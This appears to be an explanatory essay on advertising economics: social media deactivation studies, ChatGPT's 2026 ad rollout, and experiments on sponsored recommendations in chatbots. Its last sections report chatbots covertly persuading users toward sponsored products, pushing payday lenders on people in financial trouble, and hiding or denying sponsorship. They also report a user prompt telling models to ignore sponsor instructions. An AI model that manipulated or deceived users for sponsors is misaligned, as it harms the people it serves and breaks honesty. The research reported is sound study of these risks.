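The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit alone but would give up $24 for everyone to quit. The difference implies that being the only person off TikTok is $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus. The figure for Instagram is $53. People who were already off the apps put their own loss somewhat lower, at $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, which makes sense because those who mind least about being left out are the most likely to stay off. But only 25 of the students did not use Instagram.

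The students disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. The median TikTok user would have paid about $10 for a shutdown, while the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept one. When asked simply whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, only 33% of its users said yes, though 60% would pay for a four-week shutdown. Some may have liked the idea of a month off without wanting the app gone for good. Among Instagram users, however, 57% preferred a world without the app, which is more than would pay for a shutdown.

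The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students were just expressing a dislike of phones or big technology companies. Students valued having the map apps on campus, and only 5% wanted a world without them. The researchers also asked students who wanted a world without a social app why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. For TikTok, 40% mentioned this fear and a third mentioned addiction.

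The main weakness is that no shutdown took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers never came close. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of success at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the app. Still, each student had only a tiny chance of making the decision, so they risked little by expressing disapproval. About half of the users who started the survey refused to take part in a deactivation study, and they probably liked the apps more. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take breaks from social media, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues disclose in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

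The students' answers suggest that a voluntary pact to quit would be hard to keep, because the average user wanted almost $40 to leave even when the others were asked to leave too. The students face much the same dilemma as the cigarette companies did over advertising.

A social network that charged a fee could trap people in the same way, since the student in the example would pay up to $40 a month rather than be left out. But ad funding keeps the price at zero, so more people join and staying off becomes harder. Either kind of company can also gain by making life worse for nonusers. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X blocks them from seeing full threads.

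For the apps to be negative-sum compared with no apps, students would also have to lose more than the companies and advertisers gain. If Instagram earned about as much per student as Facebook did per North American user, and the ads were worth that much to society, the gain might exceed the average user's $6 loss, depending on what Instagram costs to run. The losses from TikTok would be much harder to outweigh, especially if we include losses to people who don't use it.

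### What happens when people quit

If quitting alone were as unpleasant as these students expected, people who did it should feel worse. In experiments they feel slightly better.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less than the control group and wanted less money to give it up again.

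In a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Before and after, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

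| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of someone at the 50th percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Size compared with an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |
| Less time on the app, minutes a day | 37 | 20 |
| Less time on all phone apps, minutes a day | 9 | about 0 |

These effects are small. Averaged across the two apps and three questions, they are equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result might be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram, moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

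People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Many of them therefore replaced one ad-funded service with another, and the study did not compare social media with life offline. Their friends also stayed on the platforms, so the study can't show what would happen if everyone left. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part. The study also took place before an election, which is an unusual period, although the effects were not significantly larger among people who were more involved in politics.

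People may ask for so much money to give up social media, even though it slightly lowers their mood, because they value things other than mood. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024), which draws on the same 2020 experiment, found that people who left Facebook knew less general news, though they may also have believed less misinformation. People may also overestimate how much they will miss. Valuations dropped after the 2018 experiment, which supports this explanation, and Bursztyn and colleagues accept that the fear of being left out may partly be a misjudgment. If so, the payments people ask for overstate what social media is worth to them, even when they quit alone.

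Researchers have begun to run experiments of this kind with AI too, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

### Facebook without ads

Unlike these experiments, one that Facebook has run since 2013 separates the ads from the rest of the service, by keeping ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of users. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person a single random amount between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and used the share who refused each amount to estimate the payment the median user would want for leaving.

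The median value of Facebook was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible effects of ads range from lowering the value by $3.06 a month to raising it by $1.25. The ads may bother people very little, or they may bother some people and help others find things they want to buy.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that ads make social media much worse for the people who use it. Some users had gone up to nine years without ads in their feeds, so even slow effects, like those Pandora found, had time to appear. The fear of being left out may inflate both medians, but it should do so by about the same amount, so the trap has little effect on the difference between them.

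A nuisance cost of $3 would be less than Facebook earned per user even in Europe, where it made only about $5 a month. The typical user therefore probably loses less from the ads than advertisers pay to show them. This fits Judge Boasberg's conclusion that users dislike Meta's ads only slightly. But comparing medians could miss a minority of users who hate the ads.

People who saw ads on Facebook spent 9.4% less time there than people who didn't, but valued it about as much. Ads may lead people to other sites, or the posts shown in place of ads may take up time without adding much value, like the excess posts in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

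These results call for some caution. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. Only about 4% of the people who saw the survey invitation answered the question about money. Those who hate ads most may already have left Facebook, though the people who saw ads had been members for slightly longer on average, the opposite of what you would expect if ads were driving many people away. The stated amounts are also rough. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had said they would accept, but only 170 did, and only 113 of those stayed off Facebook for the month.

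The more important limitation is that the few users who saw no ads used the same Facebook as the users who saw them. The company designed its feed, notifications and ranking while earning nearly all its money from ads. If you had cut the commercials out of *I Love Lucy* for half its viewers, you could have found out how annoying the commercials were, but not what shows the networks would have made if viewers had paid them directly.

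Suppose a Facebook designed for subscribers would be worth $40 a month to a user, before any fee, while the real one is worth $32 without ads and $31 with them. The experiment would correctly measure the $1 cost of the ads, but not the $8 lost by designing the service around advertising. Now suppose the subscribers' version would be worth only $25, because a fee would have kept the user's friends away. Ad funding would then have made the service worth $6 more to the user, even with the ads, but the experiment would still measure only their $1 cost.

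Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they measured what happens when one person stops seeing ads, not when everyone does. If Facebook dropped ads, the posts people see and the products and prices in shops could also change. They expect some of these changes to hurt users, and cite research in which American markets became more concentrated and prices rose after online ads became less effective. To measure the effect of ad funding on the whole service, researchers would need to compare groups of friends on two versions of a network, one designed to earn money from ads and the other from subscriptions.

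## Advertising in AI chatbots since 2025

ChatGPT ran for more than three years without ads, whereas Facebook sold them almost from the start. The first ChatGPT ads are therefore poor evidence of what happens when a company designs a chatbot around advertising. They are better evidence of how a company's rules change once it has advertisers, because OpenAI published its rules before selling any ads.

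In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" that paused work on advertising, according to PPC Land. OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026 and began showing ads on 9 February.

### How an ad reaches the user

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the system as of October 2026. Ads can appear on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States, but not on more expensive plans such as Plus and Pro. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, based on the age users give and a model that estimates age from signals such as topics and hours of use. It also keeps ads out of Temporary Chats, which don't use saved memories, and away from sensitive topics such as personal health and politics.

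When a conversation qualifies for ads, OpenAI's ad system looks for suitable ones based on what the user seems to want, the text of each ad, the page it links to and hints from the advertiser. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. If it is off, the system can still use the current conversation. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

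If several ads qualify, the system ranks them by factors including relevance and advertisers' bids. At first advertisers paid for each view. They can now pay for each click instead, or have OpenAI look for people who are likely to buy.

Suppose a camping shop will pay $30 for each sale, and 3% of the people who see its ad click on it. If 5% of those who click buy a tent, each view is worth 4.5 cents. Now suppose the ad is shown to people who have told ChatGPT that they need a two-person tent for under $200 by Friday. If 20% of those who click buy one, each view is worth 18 cents. The more people tell ChatGPT about what they want to buy, the more OpenAI can earn from the ads.

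The winning ad usually appears in a labelled box below the answer. ChatGPT has no access to the ad unless the user chooses to ask about it. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, not the conversation or the user's name. They can also install OpenAI's "pixel", code that reports purchases on their websites to OpenAI.

### The January principles

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

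- Mission alignment: advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and they are always separate and labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
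- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The post also set narrower limits for the first test. Ads would be shown only to logged-in American adults, at the bottom of answers, and would not appear near the topics of health, mental health or politics. OpenAI presented these limits as a starting point, so relaxing one does not break a promise the way violating a principle would.

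| 2026 | What changed | Compared with the original terms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | US test begins for logged-in adults on Free and Go | As announced |
| 16–17 April | Ads reach Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Larger scale |
| By early May | Logged-out Americans see ads | Limit relaxed |
| 5 May | US businesses can buy ads themselves and pay per click | Larger scale, new way to pay |
| By 18 August | Advertisers can bid for purchases and target custom audiences | No principle broken, but more data used |
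| Late August | Ads reach 31 European countries | Larger scale |
| 16 September | OpenAI launches Sponsored Agents | Limit on what advertisers see relaxed |
| October | Ads appear while ChatGPT generates images | Limit on placement relaxed |
| 21 October | Advertisers number 100,000 | Larger scale |
| After 30 November | Annualized run rate reaches $3 billion | Larger scale |

The April dates come from The Keyword. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported in May that American advertisers could reach logged-out users. The May and August entries come from OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

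Reports disagree about how many countries have ads, with counts including 83 and 89. The best figure for the end of August is OpenAI's own, "over 40", from *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It fits the company's earlier announcements, which covered the United States, eight other countries and then 31 in Europe. That same day OpenAI opened self-service ad buying in India, the Middle East and North Africa, but adding every country there would bring the total only to about 60. The higher counts may include territories, or places where businesses can buy ads but users don't yet see them.

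### Which limits OpenAI relaxed

OpenAI had a commercial reason to show ads to logged-out users. AdExchanger reported that some advertisers in the pilot were unhappy because they couldn't spend as much as they wanted, and including logged-out users let them reach more people. But OpenAI's protection for minors applies to accounts, so it doesn't cover children who are logged out. OpenAI says ads for logged-out users are suitable for all ages, but this protects children less than showing them no ads.

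The rule for choosing between ads also changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers qualified, the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. By October, advertisers' bids counted too, so a less relevant ad could presumably win if its advertiser bid more.

OpenAI still offers a free way to avoid ads, as it promised, but the option seems to have become more restrictive. In February, OpenAI announced that free users could avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages. By October, people who chose this option could also lose tools such as image generation and deep research.

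MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described what was probably an early test of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an ad opened a chat with an AI agent for that business. The agent could answer questions, recommend products and collect customers' details. OpenAI had said in January that people might soon be able to question an ad directly. Advertisers see the messages users send them but not the rest of those users' chats. ChatGPT's own answers can stay independent, but a user might now get advice from ChatGPT and then a sales pitch from another chatbot in the same app.

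The image-generation format shows several pictures from one advertiser while the user waits, then disappears when the image is ready. It probably bothers users little, since they are waiting anyway.

The limit on sensitive topics is harder to judge. In February OpenAI said ads could not appear near "health", but by October it had changed this to "personal health" on its help page. When SE Ranking tested prompts about healthcare for *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of them, while Google's conversational search feature, AI Mode, did so on only 2.64%. SE Ranking sells search-marketing software, and some of its healthcare prompts may have been harmless questions about products. Even so, OpenAI clearly allows ads near some topics that a reader of the February announcement would call health.

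### Whether OpenAI has kept its principles

None of these changes clearly breaks any of the five principles. The evidence on answer independence is encouraging but incomplete. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*, which covers the SE Ranking study, advertisers appeared among the sources of ChatGPT's answers in 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google AI Mode. The low figure is consistent with ads having no influence, but an answer could favour an advertiser without citing it, and advertisers could be cited simply because their websites are useful. A better test would compare answers to the same questions with and without ads.

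Longer use of ChatGPT brings OpenAI more money, though outsiders can't easily check whether the company optimises for time spent. In June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported ads on about 13% of the more than 400,000 responses it analysed. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, reported by PPC Land, 100 responses with ads at that frequency would earn about 78 cents.

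On 26 March, about six weeks into its ad test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that people rarely dismissed ads. In August it said, more vaguely, that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

OpenAI gave no figures with either statement and didn't explain how it measures trust. The March result may well be right, given how little ads seemed to matter to Facebook's users. But six weeks is a short test, and ads took far longer than that to have their full effect on Pandora's listeners.

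Ads may also make people share less with a chatbot even if they keep using it. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistant introduced ads. Someone who leaves out personal details gets less useful advice, and a measure of trust might not detect this.

### How many ads people see, and who sees them

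How often ChatGPT shows ads depends heavily on the subject. The lowest rate Robinson found was 6.7%, for prompts about games. SE Ranking found ads on 25.94% of commercial prompts, not far below the 29.45% in Google AI Mode, although ChatGPT had only one ad slot per answer.

About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt. In both the relationships category and the news and politics category, more than half were unrelated. These unrelated ads fall short of the useful, well-matched advertising that OpenAI promised, though a new system with few advertisers may have little to choose from.

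The first academic audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, appeared on 5 August. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product.

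Accounts with lower-income profiles were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference would cut the odds by about 64%. Because 0.98 is rounded, the reduction could be from 53% to 72%.

The researchers couldn't tell why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted some accounts more than others, or some simulated users' conversations may have attracted more ads. The result doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and the number of ads, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

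*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. The income gap among all ChatGPT users is probably larger than in the audit, because people who can afford Plus or Pro see no ads.

### How much money the ads bring in

OpenAI's ad business reached an annualized run rate of $100 million in March and $1 billion by the end of August. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

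A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and Cyber Monday is one of the best times of year to sell ads. A $3 billion rate means earning about $8 million a day, which OpenAI may not keep up in January. If revenue grew steadily between the reported figures, ads will earn less than $1 billion in all of 2026. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue that year, so ads would provide less than 3% of it.

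That would also fall short of the company's hopes. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected "low billions" from ads in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports goals of $2.5 billion for the year and $100 billion by 2030.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even the $3 billion rate is less than $3 per user per year. Facebook earned far more in North America in 2022, at $16 per user per month. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT users are on plans or in countries without ads. Many conversations also have little to do with shopping. An OpenAI executive said that 20% of users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*.

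It is not yet clear whether advertisers are making money. OpenAI says one online shop earned three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent on ads. At the 30% margin that Shapiro and colleagues assumed, the shop would have lost ten cents per dollar of advertising, and more if some of those customers, like eBay's, would have bought anyway. OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of one partner's traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers, which is a better sign.

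### What other AI companies do

Google put ads in AI answers before OpenAI did, but in its search engine. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google introduced ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by December. By September 2026 Google was using both the user's question and the AI's answer to choose these ads. Its chatbot, Gemini, had no ads in early 2026, though Search Engine Land reported in March that Google had not ruled them out.

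Microsoft has a policy similar to OpenAI's. It sells ads in its Copilot assistant, keeps them separate from the answers and says they should not influence what the assistant writes. It has also said that using the whole conversation makes Copilot's ads more relevant.

Meta uses conversations with its AI features to help personalise ads on its other apps, a practice it announced in October 2025. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking could then see ads for boots on Instagram. By September 2026 Meta was also selling plans that allowed more AI use, while keeping the basic assistant free. Keeping ads out of the chat avoids interrupting it but doesn't address people's concerns about how Meta uses what they write.

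Anthropic has made the strongest commitment against advertising. According to the May 2026 paper *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, the company says Claude will remain ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users didn't ask for.

Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024. By February 2026, unlike OpenAI, it was backing away from ads because they might make people doubt its answers. In August 2025, Elon Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot. That would go further than OpenAI's labelled boxes, because the payment could affect the answer itself.

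### Choosing quality, ads and prices together

A television station in Anderson and Coate's model chooses only how many ads to show. An AI company also chooses how good a service to give each customer, because a better model or a longer answer costs more to run. *Monetizing Intelligence*, by Ji, Xu and Feng, models a single company that makes these choices and sets subscription prices at the same time. A customer gets

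θq(1 − δα) − T

and the company earns from that customer

T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − βq²/2

where θ is how much the customer values quality, q the quality supplied, α the ad load from 0 to 1, and T the price of the plan. Ads at full load destroy a fraction δ of the service's usefulness, for example because people trust it less or tell it less. The company earns r(α − α²/2) from ads whatever the quality, and λqα more when the service is better, since a model that understands a request can match ads to it. The last term is the cost of computing, which falls as β falls.

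The company can't see how much each person values quality, so it has to design plans that people will choose for themselves. The table applies the paper's formulas to three customers, using the parameter values from one of its illustrations (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15 and β = 1). One unit of value is $100.

| | Casual user (θ = 0.5) | Regular user (θ = 0.75) | Heavy user (θ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
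| **Subscriptions only** | | | |
| Quality | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Price | – | $31.25 | $56.00 |
| Customer keeps | $0 | $6.25 | $16.00 |
| **With advertising** | | | |
| Quality supplied | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Ad load | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| Quality after harm from ads | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Price | $3.00 | $14.08 | $59.75 |
| Customer keeps | $1.00 | $4.29 | $12.25 |

Advertising gives the casual user a cheap service where there was none before. The regular user pays much less, but the loss in quality outweighs the saving. The heavy user sees no ads and gets the same service as before, but pays $3.75 more. The company used to keep the price for heavy users down so that they wouldn't switch to a cheaper plan, but ads have made the cheaper plans less attractive, so it can now charge them more.

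In the example, customers as a group are about 17% worse off with advertising. The company gains more than customers lose, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, this holds whenever the most expensive plan stays ad-free. But the comparison is with an ad-free, profit-maximising monopoly that serves only half of potential customers. The result would be less favourable to advertising if the comparison were with a competitive market with cheap subscriptions.

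### Limits on ads and cheaper computing

A legal limit on ads can help customers or hurt them. In another of the paper's examples, a full load of ads removes 90% of the service's usefulness. Capping the ad load at 78% of the maximum leaves customers 55% better off than with no cap, and 18% better off than with a ban on ads. The cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to offer heavy users a better deal, while leaving enough ad revenue to fund some service for casual users.

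With the numbers in the table, a slight cap would make customers worse off in total, because the company would stop offering a useful service to some of the people who value it least. A complete ban would make customers better off in total, but casual users would lose their service. A regulator who saw a slight cap hurt customers could wrongly conclude that a stricter one would hurt them more.

According to the paper, a slight cap on ads is guaranteed to produce a gain only if ads at full load destroy more than five-eighths of the service's usefulness and better service raises ad revenue by enough. A labelled ad box below an answer probably does far less damage than that. Sponsored recommendations inside answers could do more.

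Cheaper computing has more consistently good effects. As the cost of computing, β, falls, the company improves the service for some users and shows fewer ads to others, and no customer is worse off. With the numbers in the table, halving β would raise the share of people on ad-free plans from 15% to 22%. People who already see the maximum number of ads would get a better service but see just as many ads.

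Total ad revenue can still rise, because each remaining ad appears in a better conversation and earns more. In one example, halving computing costs raises ad revenue by 3.6% even though nobody sees more ads. Rising ad revenue therefore doesn't prove that users are seeing more ads.

An extension shows how the separate plans could disappear. If better service raises ad revenue enough, the company gives everyone the best quality it can produce, with a full ad load and no subscription. Google's search engine has long worked roughly like this. But an improvement would have to bring in more ad revenue per user than any user would pay for it. OpenAI seems far from meeting that condition, since ads provide less than 3% of its revenue.

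The model leaves out competition, so it can't be used to predict what OpenAI will charge while Google, Anthropic and others offer alternatives. It also assumes that better answers make ads more valuable. This is plausible because Google and Microsoft say they use conversations to match ads, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. Finally, the model assumes that the people who particularly dislike ads are the same people who particularly value quality, but someone might be happy with a basic chatbot and still hate seeing ads in it.

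## Sponsored recommendations inside AI answers

A *sponsored recommendation* is a paid product suggestion inside an AI answer. ChatGPT's ads, by contrast, appear below its answers, and OpenAI says they do not influence what the answers contain. As of May 2026, no major AI company had publicly described an auction for placement inside answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. The evidence on how sponsored recommendations affect users comes from experiments in which researchers played the part of the AI company.

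### How payment could change an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best running shoes under $100. A new shoe brand could pay to have its material included in what the chatbot reads before answering, so that the answer mentions its shoe alongside established ones. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, call this a generative ad. Unlike a banner, it changes the answer itself. Similarly, a coding assistant might suggest a commercial program when a free one would do.

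The most visible way for a chatbot to advertise is to name a product. It could also describe a whole category more favourably, steer what the user does next, or gradually change what the user wants over many conversations. These other methods may leave no brand name in the text to label as sponsored.

*Generative AI Advertising* defines commercial influence as

P(x with payment) − P(x without payment)

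where P(x) is the chance that the chatbot recommends product x to a given user in a given conversation. If it would suggest a shoe 10% of the time anyway, and does so 25% of the time once the maker pays, the influence is 15 percentage points. You can't see this in a single answer, because the chatbot might have suggested the same shoe for free. Someone has to compare many answers with and without the payment, which is much easier for the company than for outsiders.

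A sponsor's influence could also outlast its payments. Companies partly train chatbots on how people react to the chatbots' answers. Wu and Bao warn that if sponsored answers get into the training data unmarked, later models may keep favouring the sponsor.

### An experiment with book shoppers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer people's choices. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made one in five of the books that came up "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

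- Search: people typed queries and saw ten results per page, with two sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- Chat, placement only: the chatbot retrieved five books per lookup and showed the sponsored one first, with neutral descriptions.
- Chat, persuasion: the display was the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Chat, labelled persuasion: people also got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books.
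- Chat, hidden persuasion: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Each person scored the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across people.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
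|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with a chatbot did not, on its own, significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them won over almost half of those who would have chosen an unsponsored book with placement only. The results did not differ significantly between the five models used, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

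The chatbots praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about each one than about each unsponsored book. They rarely made things up. They also added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot added more caveats to the unsponsored books and described those books more flatly. The study didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices.

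The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but this could be due to chance. The margin of error includes both a drop of about 12 points and no drop at all, and the researchers tested the two versions two weeks apart on different people. More than half of those who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. In the search experiment by Edelman and Gilchrist, clearer labels reduced ad clicks by about a quarter. Labels may work less well in a chat because they mark only the sponsored book, while what the chatbot writes about the other books also helps persuade people.

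This experiment is stronger evidence that chatbots can steer people than that the steering harms them. The books came from readers' lists of the decade's best, and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so they were probably about as good as the rest. Real sponsors might pay to promote something worse or more expensive. They might also match products to people better, which would make the persuasion more effective.

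The researchers also offered people $1 to give up their chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. I find this unconvincing. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so few of the people who gave up a book for a dollar, a majority in every condition, can have cared much about their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1 point in the search condition.

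### Whether people notice ads in an answer

People can notice a brand in an answer without realising it is an ad. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group got ordinary answers, a second got answers with product mentions added, and a third got answers with product mentions and a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

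At least two-thirds of the people in each group with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for sources. With GPT-4o, the better of the two models, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads.

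But when the researchers asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative. A company that hid ads in its answers could therefore get good satisfaction scores until its users found out. Each group had only about 30 people, so the comparison of ratings is rough. The chatbot also mentioned products almost eight times per conversation, which is probably more than a company would risk.

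Ads can also end up in text that the user passes on to others. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and got a draft praising the design tool Canva. An employer reading the letter would not have seen the "Sponsored" link and would have taken the ad for the applicant's own opinion.

Several participants asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues suggest letting people control ads by talking to the chatbot, which would help only if it told the truth about the ads.

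### What chatbots do for a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a gentler instruction. They asked 23 models to act as travel-booking assistants and encouraged them to favour certain airlines, without requiring it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

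Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

The models recommended the sponsor's flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to poorer ones (49%). The amount the company stood to earn had much less effect. When *Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up study, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by almost 80. Paying $1,300 instead of $600 for much the same trip still leaves a rich traveller $700 worse off, though the loss does them less harm than it would a poorer one.

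In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or schedules. But on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases, which checking the facts in the answers would not reveal.

The most worrying test involved payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The researchers told each model to promote these lenders if doing so was necessary for the user's benefit, and a user in financial trouble then asked for advice. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, but in another test it nearly always failed to disclose that a flight was sponsored.

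These models were following instructions, so the results don't show that they would favour advertisers without being told to. Instructions to put the customer first made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1's rate was often still above 90% when it was told to consider only the customer's interests. A company that promises to put customers first would need to test whether its chatbot does so.

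### What a user can ask for

Users can partly protect themselves by telling the chatbot how to choose. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to the flight question on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
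| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the table may have contributed less than the title suggests. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The study did not test a table alone.

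The exact size of the problem is uncertain because other AI models classified the answers. On the same answers from the open models, the rate without any added request ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model classified them. With the table request, the rate stayed below 2% with every classifying model.

A rule like this is easy to write for flights that differ mainly in price, but much harder to write for novels, or for medical advice where the user doesn't know what a good answer looks like. The models in the experiment were also given both flights. If a real chatbot never looked up the cheaper flight, asking for a table would produce one without that flight.

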